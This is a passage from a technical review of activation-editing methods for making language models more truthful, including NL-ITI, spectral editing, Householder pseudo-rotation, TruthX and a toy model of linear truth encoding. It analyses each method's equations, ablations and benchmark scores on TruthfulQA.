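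*From Directions to Cones* provides the best evidence that several directions can change behaviour. It trained its vectors for their effect on the model's yes-or-no answers rather than for classification. The researchers drew 64 random non-negative combinations from each cone and removed each one from the model's activations while it judged simple true statements. In Qwen2.5-7B, this switched 100% of the correct answers to incorrect ones for every cone from one to five dimensions. In Gemma-2-9B, it still switched 97.3% for the five-dimensional cone.

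Smaller models support fewer dimensions. In Gemma-2-2B, the share of answers switched fell from 100% with one or two dimensions to 27.1% with five. In all five models, a single direction switched at least 98.6% of the answers. A cone with several dimensions shows that many different vectors can switch answers, which is a reason to expect that a good one is easy to find, but it doesn't show that using more of them makes a stronger edit. These experiments also made true answers false, on simple facts that the models already knew, which may well be easier than the reverse.

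Vectors found by classification can fail completely as edits. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it about real and invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia. From the fifth layer on, a linear probe separated the real from the invented perfectly. Two detection directions built in different ways also separated them almost perfectly, although the directions were nearly orthogonal. When used as edits, one direction cut the rate of invented answers from about 70% to 40%, while the other, a mean difference between the two sets of questions, increased it.

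That failure is also a reason to be careful with the mean difference, which works well for ITI when it compares true answers with false ones. Galeone and colleagues computed theirs from the questions, before the model had generated any answer, so it captured what the model was responding to rather than how it should respond.

Galeone and colleagues had much more success when they turned one of the detection directions 15 degrees toward a vector that promotes the opening words of a refusal. Refusals rose from 13% to 60% on a hard set of invented facts with plausible names, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora. The 15-degree rotation is smaller than Truth Forest's 21 degrees, so a modest change of angle can have a large effect. Galeone and colleagues chose the direction of the turn by looking at what the model would write, whereas Truth Forest turns toward whatever else separates the training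 answers.

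## Choosing heads with a nonlinear probe, and making the edit itself nonlinear

Truth Forest trains more probes than ITI, but all of them are linear. *NL-ITI* (Hoscilowicz et al., 2024) replaces the linear probe in each head with a small neural network, which can separate true answers from false ones with a curved boundary. The name stands for Non-Linear ITI, but only the probe is nonlinear. It affects which heads are selected, and each selected head still gets one constant vector. Other methods make the edit itself nonlinear, so that the change to an activation depends on the activation. A method can use a nonlinear probe, a nonlinear edit, or both.

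### How Non-Linear ITI works

When ITI shifts heads along the mean difference, it uses the probes only to rank the heads, so a better classifier can replace them without any other change to the procedure. Samsung's code repository for the paper *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* keeps ranking and editing separate. One script trains a network on each head's activations and scores it. Another edits the heads with the best scores, using a direction and a standard deviation from stored activations.

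The other change concerns the tokens. ITI reads each head at the last token of the answer, while Non-Linear ITI averages the head's output over the last $m$ tokens:

$$\bar{x}_l^h = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T} x_{l,t}^h$$

Here $T$ is the position of the last token. The method uses these averages both to train the probes and to compute the vector it adds. Samsung's example commands set $m$ to 2. Since averaging is linear, the mean difference between averaged activations equals the average of the mean differences at each position. The direction therefore depends less on features specific to the final token, such as activity related to ending the answer. Like Truth Forest's Random Peek, this probably helps because the edit has to work in the middle of an answer.

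The formula for the added vector is ambiguous. As printed, it averages activations but doesn't subtract the average for false answers. Taken literally, it would give a very different edit. About 44% of TruthfulQA's reference answers are true, so the average on true answers is

$$\mu^{+} = \mu + 0.56\,(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-})$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all answers. If $\mu$ is much larger than the mean difference, as it usually will be when true and false answers share most of their content, an edit along $\mu^{+}$ would mostly exaggerate what all answers have in common. Samsung's instructions include an option for choosing the dataset that supplies the direction but don't explain the calculation. A difference of means is the likelier reading, because the method builds on ITI, but anyone reimplementing it from the formula alone could easily get this wrong.

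### What the probe and the averaging each contribute

Hoscilowicz and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B-chat, whose MC1 score without an edit was 33.54. Their ablation removes one change at a time, and together with plain ITI this fills in all four combinations:

| | Last token only | Average of several tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 36.35 (ITI) | 42.96 |
| Nonlinear probe | 40.75 | 50.19 (full method) |

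Averaging adds 6.6 points with a linear probe and 9.4 with a nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe adds 4.4 points without averaging and 7.2 with it. As in Truth Forest, the less advertised change, here averaging, has the larger effect. But Truth Forest's extra probes added almost nothing once Random Peek was in place, whereas the nonlinear probe still adds several points on top of averaging. Even the smallest of these differences, 4.4 points, is about 36 of the 817 questions.

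The abstract understates the result. It reports a relative improvement of more than 16% over ITI, but 50.19 is 38% higher than ITI's 36.35. The 16% seems to come from the gap of 16.65 percentage points between 50.19 and the unedited model's score. The abstract also reports a 10% relative improvement over Truth Forest, which matches a gap of 10.89 points, but the relative gain is about 28%.

The 50.19 figure may also be somewhat too high. Samsung notes that the paper's results came from a hyperparameter search over the number of heads and the strength. TruthfulQA has no separate test set, so the repository uses two-fold cross-validation, as ITI does. If the researchers picked the best setting by its score on the test halves, that score is partly luck, and the comparison is fair only if ITI got an equally thorough search. But a search like this probably can't account for a lead of nearly 14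 points.

Larger networks did worse than small ones, which Hoscilowicz and colleagues attribute to overfitting. This is plausible because half of TruthfulQA supplies about 3,000 labelled answers, while a network with 128 inputs and a single hidden layer of 100 units has about 13,000 weights. A flexible probe also has more ways to exploit superficial differences between TruthfulQA's true and false answers. The decision tree that exploited such differences without seeing the questions was also a nonlinear classifier. The researchers also ran the full method on ARC, MMLU and OpenBookQA, three multiple-choice benchmarks of general knowledge and science.

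### The heads a constant edit can't use

A nonlinear probe has its greatest advantage over a linear one on the heads where a constant vector is least useful. Suppose that in some head, the activations for true answers form two groups, one on each side of the activations for false answers. A small network can separate true from false perfectly and would rank this head near the top, while a linear probe would fail. But the average for true answers lies between the two groups and coincides with the average for false answers, so the mean difference is zero apart from noise.

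ITI would still shift this head's activations strongly, because it uses the same number of standard deviations whether the direction is good or just noise. Even with a perfect direction, a constant shift would move some false answers toward one group of true answers while pushing the other group of true answers into the false region.

So the gain from the nonlinear probe can't come mainly from heads like that. It more likely comes from better ranking of heads where the averages differ but true and false answers also have different spreads. When two bell-shaped clouds have different covariance matrices, the best boundary between them is quadratic, so a linear probe can underrate a head whose mean difference is usable. One could instead rank heads by the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. This measures how well the planned edit separates the two groups, and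 it needs no probe.

### Following a classifier's gradient

To make full use of a nonlinear classifier, an edit can follow the classifier's gradient, the direction in which its output rises fastest. A linear probe's gradient always points along $\theta$, so only the size of the push can vary. For a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)+c)$, the gradient is

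$$\nabla_x \log p = (1-p)\sum_{j\,:\,(Wx+b)_j>0} w_j\,W_j$$

where $W_j$ is the $j$th row of $W$. The sum runs only over the hidden units that are active for this particular $x$, so the direction changes whenever a different set of units becomes active. In the example with two groups of true answers, the gradient can move each false answer toward the nearer group.

*Steering smarter*, an article from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, describes one method of this type, K-Steering. The method trains a single nonlinear classifier for several attributes and uses the classifier's gradients to guide the model as it generates text. Unlike ITI's edit, this one can't be built into the model's bias terms, because it needs a new gradient for each activation.

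Edits that vary with the activation could in principle correct both affirmative and negated statements, which no constant vector can do in Bürger and colleagues' model. In that model, a statement's coordinates along the general direction $t_G$ and the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ have the same sign if it is affirmative and opposite signs if it is negated, so the sign of their product determines which shift the statement needs. A small network can approximate this product, which is not a linear function of the activation.

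However, a network trained only to detect truth may never learn to do this. The coordinate along $t_G$ already separates true statements from false ones, so the classifier doesn't need $t_P$, and its gradient may have no component in that direction. Following the gradient produces activations that the classifier rates as true, but these may differ from the ones the model would have produced for a true statement. ITI's probe directions have the same problem.

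### Spectral editing

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment*, avoid classifiers altogether. For each training question, they record three activations at the last token: $h$ for the prompt alone, $h^{+}$ for the prompt with a truthful answer, and $h^{-}$ for the prompt with a false one. They work on the outputs of multilayer perceptrons rather than attention heads. From $n$ questions they compute two cross-covariance matrices, which show how the model's default activations vary together with its activations on true and on false answers:

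$$\Omega^{+} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\,(h_i^{+})^{\top}, \qquad \Omega^{-} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\,(h_i^{-})^{\top}$$

A singular value decomposition of each matrix ranks directions from the most strongly shared to the least. The method keeps enough of the top directions of $\Omega^{+}$ to cover 99.8% of the squared singular values in the best truthfulness setting. From $\Omega^{-}$ it removes the top directions and keeps the rest. It projects each activation $z$ onto both sets, adds the two results and rescales each coordinate so that its average size over the text matches the original.

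The sum has a simple interpretation. If $P$ is the projection onto the top directions of $\Omega^{+}$ and $Q$ the projection onto the removed top directions of $\Omega^{-}$, then before rescaling the edit is

$$z \;\longrightarrow\; Pz + (I-Q)z = z + (P-Q)\,z$$

If the two matrices had the same top directions, the edit would change nothing. It amplifies what belongs only to the truthful set and removes what belongs only to the false one. Unlike ITI's push, the edit depends on the activation, but apart from the rescaling it just multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix, so it is still linear.

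This explains some otherwise odd ablation results. On LLaMA-2-7B-chat, the unedited model scores 36.96 on MC1, and the full edit raises this to 39.41. Using only the truthful projection lowers the score to 26.56, and using only the other projection lowers it to 34.88, because each discards a part of the activation that the other would have supplied. Averaging the two projections instead of adding and rescaling them also lowers the score, to 35.86. Qiu and colleagues suggest that averaging disrupts the correlations between activations. A more direct explanation is that the two parts add up to roughly the original activation, so their average is only about half its size.

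The derivation assumes that all activations have mean zero. Subtracting the averages for true and false answers separately would remove the mean difference, which is the only thing that ITI's best version uses. The printed formula for $\Omega$ doesn't subtract any averages, so the mean difference may still partly affect $\Omega$.

Qiu and colleagues also compared which token positions to read. Reading the last token gave their MC1 score of 39.41, while averaging over all tokens or picking one at random left it at 36.96, the same as without editing. Non-Linear ITI and Truth Forest both gained by reading positions other than the last token, but Qiu and colleagues' average includes the prompt, which contains several worked examples and is much longer than the answer. Prompt tokens come before the answer, so their activations are the same whether the answer is true or false. Averaging seems to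 help only when it is limited to the answer's tokens.

### What spectral editing gained, and whether nonlinearity helped

Spectral editing beat ITI by 2.4 points on MC1, 39.41 to 37.01. But ITI scored only 0.05 points above the unedited model in this comparison, less than one question out of 817, so beating it means little more than beating no edit at all. In Hoscilowicz and colleagues' tests on the same model, ITI gained 2.8 points. Spectral editing was less able to exploit the style of TruthfulQA's answers, though, because it learned its projections from HaluEval, a separate collection of correct and hallucinated answers, although Qiu and colleagues did use TruthfulQA to choose the settings.

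The gain was much smaller on other models, at 0.8 points on Gemma 7B, 0.6 on Mistral 7B, 0.3 on LLaMA-2 13B and 0.1, or about one question, on LLaMA-2 70B. Generated answers hardly improved even on the 7B model with the largest gain, where the combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 33.29 to 33.66.

The version with the best MC1, 39.41, edits 21 layers and takes 21% longer to run than the unedited model, slightly more than ITI's 19%. The paper's introduction mentions a 3.67% increase in running time alongside that score, but that increase is for a version that edits four layers and scores 38.31.

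For the nonlinear version, Qiu and colleagues pass each coordinate through a function $\phi$, edit the transformed activations in the same way, and then apply an approximate inverse of $\phi$. They tried three functions: the hyperbolic tangent, the exponential linear unit (ELU), which leaves positive numbers alone and compresses negative ones, and the squared exponential

$$\phi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2\alpha^2}\right)$$

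where $\alpha$ sets the width of the curve and is not a strength. Nonlinearity made a large difference on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias in which the model must use the facts in a short passage instead of a stereotype. LLaMA-2-7B-chat scored 43.0 without an edit, 43.8 with the linear version and 56.2 with the squared exponential.

Making the edit nonlinear made no clear difference to truthfulness. Qiu and colleagues tested a nonlinear edit aimed at truthfulness and bias together, but not one aimed at truthfulness alone. The combined edit scored 37.09 on MC1, compared with 36.84 for its linear equivalent, a difference of two questions, and 36.96 without an edit. On MC2, the linear edit scored slightly higher, at 54.81 compared with 54.66.

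They had expected truthfulness to need only a linear edit, because true and false answers formed separate clusters in a t-SNE plot while biased and unbiased answers didn't. But t-SNE maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions nonlinearly. It mainly keeps nearby points together and can distort larger distances, so a gap between clusters in the plot doesn't show that a flat boundary separates them in the original space.

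The squared exponential also makes it hard to test nonlinear editing on its own, because it gives the same output for $z$ and $-z$, so no inverse can recover the sign. The inverse printed in the paper, $-2\alpha^2\log\phi$, returns $z^2$ instead of $z$. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the round trip loses information and attribute the side effects to this loss. The nonlinear bias edit changed only two layers but lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, from 22.8 to 14.9. The linear truthfulness edit lowered it by less than one point. One could separate the effect of the editing from that of the lost information by sending activations through the function and back with no projection in between.

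### Turning activations instead of shifting them

Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, found that activations in each layer of the three models they studied have nearly the same length, whether the answer is true or false. Adding a vector, as ITI does, changes that length. They argue that this forces a trade-off between a small edit that has little effect and a large one that disrupts the model. Their method turns the activation toward the true side and keeps its length.

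They first train a linear probe on each layer's activations $a$, with no constant term, so that its boundary passes through the origin. If the probe rates an activation as false, a Householder reflection gives its mirror image on the other side of the boundary:

$$\dot{a} = \left(I - \frac{2\,\theta\theta^{\top}}{\theta^{\top}\theta}\right)a$$

The activation and its mirror image define a plane, and the method rotates $a$ within this plane. A separate four-layer network predicts the angle $\gamma_1$. With $\gamma_2$ for the angle between $a$ and $\dot{a}$, the new activation is

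$$\hat{a} = \frac{\sin(\gamma_2-\gamma_1)\,a + \sin(\gamma_1)\,\dot{a}}{\sin\gamma_2}$$

Activations that the probe rates as true stay as they are. Pham and Nguyen edit the five layers with the most accurate probes.

Because $\dot{a}$ differs from $a$ only by a multiple of the probe's weight vector $\theta$, the result is always a combination of $a$ and $\theta$. The method therefore pushes along a fixed direction, much like ITI, but probe-weight directions did worse than the mean difference in ITI's comparison. The method varies whether and how far it pushes, then corrects the length of the result.

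Pham and Nguyen tested the method on half of TruthfulQA, about 409 questions. One baseline, Diff, uses a network to predict the whole vector to add from the activation. The table shows MC1, with standard errors between 2.2 and 2.5 points. ITI has no result for Mistral because its published code supports only Llama models.

| Edit | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
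| None | 29.58 | 36.43 | 54.28 |
| ITI | 33.74 | 39.85 | – |
| Diff | 33.74 | 29.34 | 50.61 |
| Reflection only | 30.07 | 35.94 | 53.79 |
| Pseudo-rotation | 51.83 | 52.32 | 55.01 |

Pseudo-rotation beats ITI by 18 points on Llama 2 and by 12 on Llama 3. On Mistral, it beats the unedited model by less than a point, well within the standard error, although Pham and Nguyen describe the improvement as substantial on all three models.

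Nonlinearity alone evidently isn't enough. Diff is the most flexible edit in the table because it can choose any direction for any activation. Yet it only ties with ITI on Llama 2 and makes the other two models worse, possibly because of its training target. A network trained to predict the difference between a false answer's activation and a true one's learns the average difference for activations like $a$. Adding that average to $a$ replaces it with the average true activation for similar cases. This erases much of what was specific to the sentence, while pseudo-rotation keeps more of the original activation.

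In the ablation, reflection alone does almost nothing, while reflection with the predicted angle adds 22 points on Llama 2, which suggests that the gain comes from the angle. One reason may be that the angle makes the edit much stronger. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, most activations lie close to any given boundary. Reflecting an activation that is six degrees from the boundary turns it by only 12 degrees, which leaves it six degrees past the boundary. The network learns to predict the angle between the activations at matching positions in a true and a false answer, where the words are often different, so this angle could be much larger. Turning the same activation by 40 degrees would leave it 34 degrees past the boundary, more than five times as far as reflection does. Turning every activation by the same large angle would test whether the gain depends on the network's individual predictions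 or only on the angle being large.

Pham and Nguyen attribute their results to treating activations as directions with fixed lengths, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of preserving length. Unlike ITI, pseudo-rotation also edits whole layers instead of heads, uses a different type of direction and a different edit strength, and leaves some activations unchanged. Rescaling activations to their original length after an ordinary ITI edit would be a much simpler test of that effect.

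The selectivity does have a measurable benefit on ordinary text. On WikiText, pseudo-rotation raises Llama 2's perplexity (the exponential of its cross-entropy) from 13.71 to only 13.72, while ITI raises it to 14.20. For Llama 3, pseudo-rotation raises it from 11.95 to 11.96, while ITI raises it to 17.05. Most activations on ordinary text must therefore get little or no rotation, which isn't possible with a constant edit.

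It also raises a problem for the multiple-choice result. In a multiple-choice test, the model only assigns probabilities to the reference answers. If the probe recognises a false answer partway through, the method rotates the activations, and a large rotation in almost any direction would make the remaining words less probable. The false answer's probability would fall while the true answers kept theirs. MC1 could therefore rise without the model becoming more likely to write true answers.

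The results for generated answers fit this explanation. Pham and Nguyen measured how often an answer's wording was closer to the true references than to the false ones. Llama 2 scored 38.4 without an edit, 41.6 with ITI and 42.3 with pseudo-rotation. Pseudo-rotation's lead over ITI is less than one point here, or about three questions, compared with 18 points on MC1. Rotating the flagged activations in a random direction would test this explanation. If MC1 rose just as much, the gain would not depend on the direction of the rotation.

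### Why truth might be linear in the first place

If models store truth along a straight line, a nonlinear edit has little to add. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of how such a line could arise. They suppose that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. In a collection of annotated news articles, 2.1% of the events with a definite label didn't happen, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. A model can therefore predict the next words better if it keeps track of whether it has just read a falsehood.

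They tested this on four-token sequences of a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Either both attributes are correct or both are random. The transformers they trained had a single layer of attention and memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but long afterwards they still predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first one. At around 7,500 batches, a linear classifier could suddenly separate true sequences from false ones, and at about the same time the models became less confident after a false first attribute.

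In a simplified version of the model, the mechanism is simple enough to write down. Let $g(x)$ be the correct attribute of subject $x$. A token that attends to a subject $x$ and a stated attribute $y$ receives

$$\zeta(x,y) = \left(\alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \alpha_1 e_x\right) + \left(\beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \beta_2 u_y\right)$$

where $e$ and $u$ are the model's input and output vectors for each word and the coefficients are positive. If the statement is true, $y$ is the correct attribute, so the first two terms concern the same subject and partly cancel, as do the last two. If it is false, nothing cancels. The squared length of $\zeta$ is therefore smaller for true statements, by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$.

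At this stage, truth is reflected in the vector's length, which a linear probe can't detect. The transformer then normalizes the vector, dividing it by its length. Where the cancellation has made the vector short, this enlarges the remaining components, including the prediction for the next attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this model a linear classifier can separate true from false with normalization but not without it.

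Because ITI reads heads before the next normalization, this gives a case of a head that only a nonlinear probe could recognise. If $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2$ and $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, the average of $\zeta$ is the same for true and false statements. A small network could detect truth from the vector's length, but the mean difference would be zero. The useful edit would be to shrink the vector, which ITI can't do. After normalization, the linear probe works.

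Real models seem to respond to a constant edit at that later stage. Ravfogel and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B simple facts to complete and found that the correct answer was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. They then added a single vector, three times the mean difference between true and false statements, to every residual stream activation in layer 11, without choosing any heads. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer even after false sentences.

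Ravfogel and colleagues say their mechanism is probably not the only possible one, and they don't expect real models to work in exactly this way. Pham and Nguyen's measurements are another reason for caution, because they found that the activations of whole layers had similar lengths for true and false answers. The lengths could still differ in particular heads.

The toy model also defines the true attribute as the one that appears most often with a subject in training. In many TruthfulQA questions, the most familiar claim is false, so a direction learned purely from frequency would push the model toward the misconceptions that ITI is supposed to correct. ITI does raise scores on these questions, so either its directions capture more than frequency or much of the gain comes from making the model more cautious.

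## Separating truth from meaning with an autoencoder before editing

Shifting an activation along a truthful direction can also change an answer's topic, wording or tone, because the activation's coordinates mix these properties with truthfulness. *TruthX* (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) tries to separate truthfulness from the rest before editing. A trained network converts each activation into two shorter vectors, one for truth and one for meaning. The method shifts only the truth vector, and the network converts that shift into a change to the original activation.

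TruthX scores far higher than ITI on TruthfulQA, but it also reads different tokens and edits different parts of the model, and no experiment in the paper isolates the autoencoder's contribution.

### Autoencoders and contrastive learning

An autoencoder is a network trained to copy its input through a bottleneck. Its encoder compresses the input into a short latent vector, and its decoder approximately reconstructs the input from that vector. The space of these vectors is called the latent space. A latent vector is too short to hold everything in the input, so training favours the features that most improve the reconstruction.

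Learning to copy its input does not, by itself, train the network to separate truth from meaning. TruthX therefore adds contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to place examples from the same group close together and far from other examples. The researcher chooses how to group the examples, so the same activations can cluster by truth in one latent space and by meaning in another.

### Which activations TruthX reads

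TruthX works on the combined output of all the attention heads in a layer and on the output of the layer's feed-forward network (multilayer perceptron). Llama-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers, so it has 64 of these outputs. Each contains 4,096 numbers, compared with 128 for a single head in ITI. Zhang and colleagues include the feed-forward networks because earlier research had linked them to stored knowledge, and they argue that leaving them out limits ITI and Truth Forest.

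The method runs the model on each training question twice, once with a true answer and once with a false one, and keeps only the activations at tokens that appear in both answers. For example, "learn", "in", "their" and "sleep" occur in both "People cannot learn in their sleep" and "People can learn languages in their sleep". The network can therefore compare "sleep" in a true sentence with "sleep" in a false one, which removes most of the difference due to the word itself.

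This also excludes an opening "No" that only the true answer contains, which partly corrects for TruthfulQA's true answers starting with a negation more often than its false ones. Attention still carries information forward, so the activation at "learn" can show that "cannot" came just before it.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, though, so a token that comes before the two answers diverge, such as "People", has the same activation in both. It would enter the training data once as true and once as false, which can only add noise. Zhang and colleagues don't mention removing such tokens.

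### Two encoders, one decoder and the losses

Two encoders process each activation $x$ separately:

$$h_{\mathrm{truth}} = \mathrm{TruthEnc}(x), \qquad h_{\mathrm{sem}} = \mathrm{SemEnc}(x)$$

Each is a small network that reduces the 4,096 numbers to 2,048 and then to 1,024. The decoder combines the two latent vectors and expands the result back to full size:

$$x' = \mathrm{Dec}\big(h_{\mathrm{sem}} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_{\mathrm{sem}}, h_{\mathrm{truth}})\big)$$

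$\mathrm{Attn}$ is an attention operation with the semantic vector as the query and the truth vector as both the key and the value. Presumably this is meant to let a token's meaning affect how its truth vector is used. But standard attention over a single key always gives that key a weight of one, so the output wouldn't depend on the query. The paper doesn't specify whether the operation splits the truth vector into several keys.

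The reconstruction loss is the mean squared error between the activation and its copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{recon}} = \mathrm{MSE}(x, x')$$

The contrastive losses share one formula. For a latent vector $s$, let $S^{+}$ be the vectors that belong with it and $S^{-}$ the vectors that don't:

$$\mathrm{CTR}(s, S^{+}, S^{-}) = -\log \frac{\sum_{s' \in S^{+}} \exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(s,s')/\tau\big)}{\sum_{s' \in S^{+}\cup S^{-}} \exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(s,s')/\tau\big)}$$

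Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The paper prints $\tau$ inside the similarity, probably a misprint, since it would have no effect there. The loss is small when $s$ is much more similar to the vectors in $S^{+}$ than to those in $S^{-}$.

In the truthful space, activations from true answers belong together, and so do activations from false answers. With $H$ for the set of all latent vectors of a given type, and $+$ and $-$ for true and false answers:

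$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{truth}} = \mathrm{CTR}(h^{+}_{\mathrm{truth}}, H^{+}_{\mathrm{truth}}, H^{-}_{\mathrm{truth}}) + \mathrm{CTR}(h^{-}_{\mathrm{truth}}, H^{-}_{\mathrm{truth}}, H^{+}_{\mathrm{truth}})$$

In the semantic space, each activation belongs with the one for the same token in the opposite answer. The loss pushes it away from other tokens with the same truth label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sem}} = \mathrm{CTR}(h^{+}_{\mathrm{sem}}, h^{-}_{\mathrm{sem}}, H^{+}_{\mathrm{sem}} \setminus h^{+}_{\mathrm{sem}}) + \mathrm{CTR}(h^{-}_{\mathrm{sem}}, h^{+}_{\mathrm{sem}}, H^{-}_{\mathrm{sem}} \setminus h^{-}_{\mathrm{sem}})$$

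Finally, an editing loss lets the network practise the edit. It swaps the truth vectors of the two activations in a pair, and the decoder should then turn each activation into the other:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{edit}} ={}& \mathrm{MSE}\big(x^{-},\, \mathrm{Dec}(h^{+}_{\mathrm{sem}} + \mathrm{Attn}(h^{+}_{\mathrm{sem}}, h^{-}_{\mathrm{truth}}))\big) \\ &+ \mathrm{MSE}\big(x^{+},\, \mathrm{Dec}(h^{-}_{\mathrm{sem}} + \mathrm{Attn}(h^{-}_{\mathrm{sem}}, h^{+}_{\mathrm{truth}}))\big)\end{aligned}$$

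The training objective is the plain sum of all four:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{recon}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{truth}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sem}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{edit}}$$

The editing loss trains the decoder to match a real activation, whereas an edit that follows a classifier's gradient has no such target. Since the mean minimises squared error, the decoder should learn to output the average activation on true answers for tokens with a similar meaning.

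### Turning a latent shift into an edit

The truthful direction is again a mean difference, but now between latent vectors:

$$\delta = \overline{H}{}^{+}_{\mathrm{truth}} - \overline{H}{}^{-}_{\mathrm{truth}}$$

While the model generates text, TruthX encodes the current activation and decodes it twice, once with its truth vector shifted by $\delta$ and once with it shifted by $-\delta$. The difference gives the edit:

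$$\Delta = \mathrm{Dec}\big(h_{\mathrm{sem}} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_{\mathrm{sem}}, h_{\mathrm{truth}}+\delta)\big) - \mathrm{Dec}\big(h_{\mathrm{sem}} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_{\mathrm{sem}}, h_{\mathrm{truth}}-\delta)\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = x + \alpha\,\Delta$$

TruthX keeps the original $x$ and uses the autoencoder only to compute the change to it. The autoencoder's copy of $x$ loses some detail, but many of these copying errors should cancel when the change is computed.

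A toy example with made-up numbers shows how this works. Suppose that activations and latent vectors have just two numbers each, that plain addition replaces the attention step, and that the decoder turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Two activations with the same truth vector but different meanings then go through the edit like this:

| Step | Activation A | Activation B |
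|---|---|---|
| Original $x$ | (1.2, 0.9) | (0.1, 2.9) |
| Semantic vector $h_{\mathrm{sem}}$ | (2, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Truth vector $h_{\mathrm{truth}}$ | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Latent shift $\delta$ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Decoded with $+\delta$ | (2, 2) | (0, 4) |
| Decoded with $-\delta$ | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Change $\Delta$ | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Edited $\hat{x}$ at $\alpha = 1$ | (3.2, 2.9) | (0.1, 4.9) |

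The same latent shift edits activations A and B differently. For A, the decoder's input changes from (0, 0) to (2, 2), and both output coordinates rise. For B, the input changes from (−2, 2) to (0, 4), but the decoder turns −2 into zero, so the first output coordinate doesn't change.

With a linear decoder and attention step, $\Delta$ would be the same for every activation, so one could add it to the model's bias terms, as with ITI. The nonlinearity lets TruthX apply something like a separate mean difference for each type of content, perhaps with different ones for affirmative and negated statements. Zhang and colleagues don't measure how much $\Delta$ varies. If the edits for different tokens were nearly parallel, their average would probably work about as well and require almost no extra computation.

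TruthX chooses where to edit by testing each module on held-out validation questions. It classifies an activation as true if its truth vector has a higher cosine similarity to the average for true answers than to the average for false ones. Accuracy reaches about 90% in some modules and is highest in the middle layers, with little difference between attention and feed-forward outputs. It then edits the ten most accurate of the 64 modules.

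### What the average gain of 20% means

According to its abstract, TruthX improves the truthfulness of 13 models by an average of 20%, meaning percentage points on True\*Info. The full results show an average True\*Info rise of 21.4 points, from about 28 to about 50, a relative gain of about 75%. MC1 rises by 14.7 points on average.

Most of the paper's analysis uses Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the table below, MC3 is the share of questions on which every true answer gets a higher probability than every false one.

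| Llama-2-7B-Chat | True (%) | Info (%) | True\*Info (%) | MC1 (%) | MC2 (%) | MC3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 37.0 | 86.3 | 31.9 | 34.6 | 51.3 | 25.1 |
| ITI | 41.7 | 77.7 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 51.6 | 25.3 |
| Truth Forest | 67.4 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 36.7 | – | – |
| TruthX | 73.0 | 89.7 | 65.5 | 54.2 | 73.9 | 44.4 |

For the ITI row, Zhang and colleagues used the published *honest_llama2_chat_7B* model, so they didn't tune ITI for this comparison. TruthX improved truthfulness here without making the model evasive. It answered "I have no comment" to 87 of the 817 questions, compared with 187 for ITI and 144 for Truth Forest.

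The True\*Info scores multiply the overall truthfulness and informativeness scores, but this doesn't exaggerate TruthX's gain. If every uninformative answer counted as truthful, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative would have risen from 23% to 63%, a larger gain than the one in the table.

The edit had different effects on other models, and informativeness fell in seven of the 13. In Baichuan2-7B-Chat, truthfulness rose from 47.9% to 93.4%, but informativeness fell from 67.0% to 38.8%, so True\*Info gained only four points. In ChatGLM3-6B-Base, True\*Info rose by 31 points, one of the largest improvements in the paper, even though truthfulness fell from 73.1% to 64.0%, because informativeness rose from 35.1% to 88.5%.

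### Two strengths, two edited models

Zhang and colleagues edited Llama-2-7B-Chat at a strength of 1.0 for generated answers and 4.5 for multiple choice, and the evaluation scripts in their *TruthX* repository use the same values. So no single edited model achieved both of the main scores, a True\*Info of 65.45 and an MC1 of 54.22. The paper doesn't report the MC1 at 1.0 or the True\*Info at 4.5.

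Both strengths are larger than they look because the edit compares two points that are $2\delta$ apart in the truthful space, while the averages for true and false answers are only $\delta$ apart. If the decoder is roughly linear over this range, a strength of 1.0 moves an activation by about twice the typical difference between its true and false versions, and a strength of 4.5 moves it by about nine times that difference.

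The edit can probably be stronger for multiple choice because the model only has to rank finished answers. It might still do this well at a strength that would ruin the sentences it writes. A user who wants a chatbot to answer questions should therefore look at the True\*Info result and ignore MC1.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the strength and the number of edited modules for generated answers. These are the True\*Info scores:

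| Modules edited | $\alpha = -1.0$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.11 | 31.29 | 32.40 | 35.66 |
| 5 | 8.57 | 50.45 | 56.81 | 62.72 |
| 10 | 7.71 | 51.70 | 59.47 | 65.45 |

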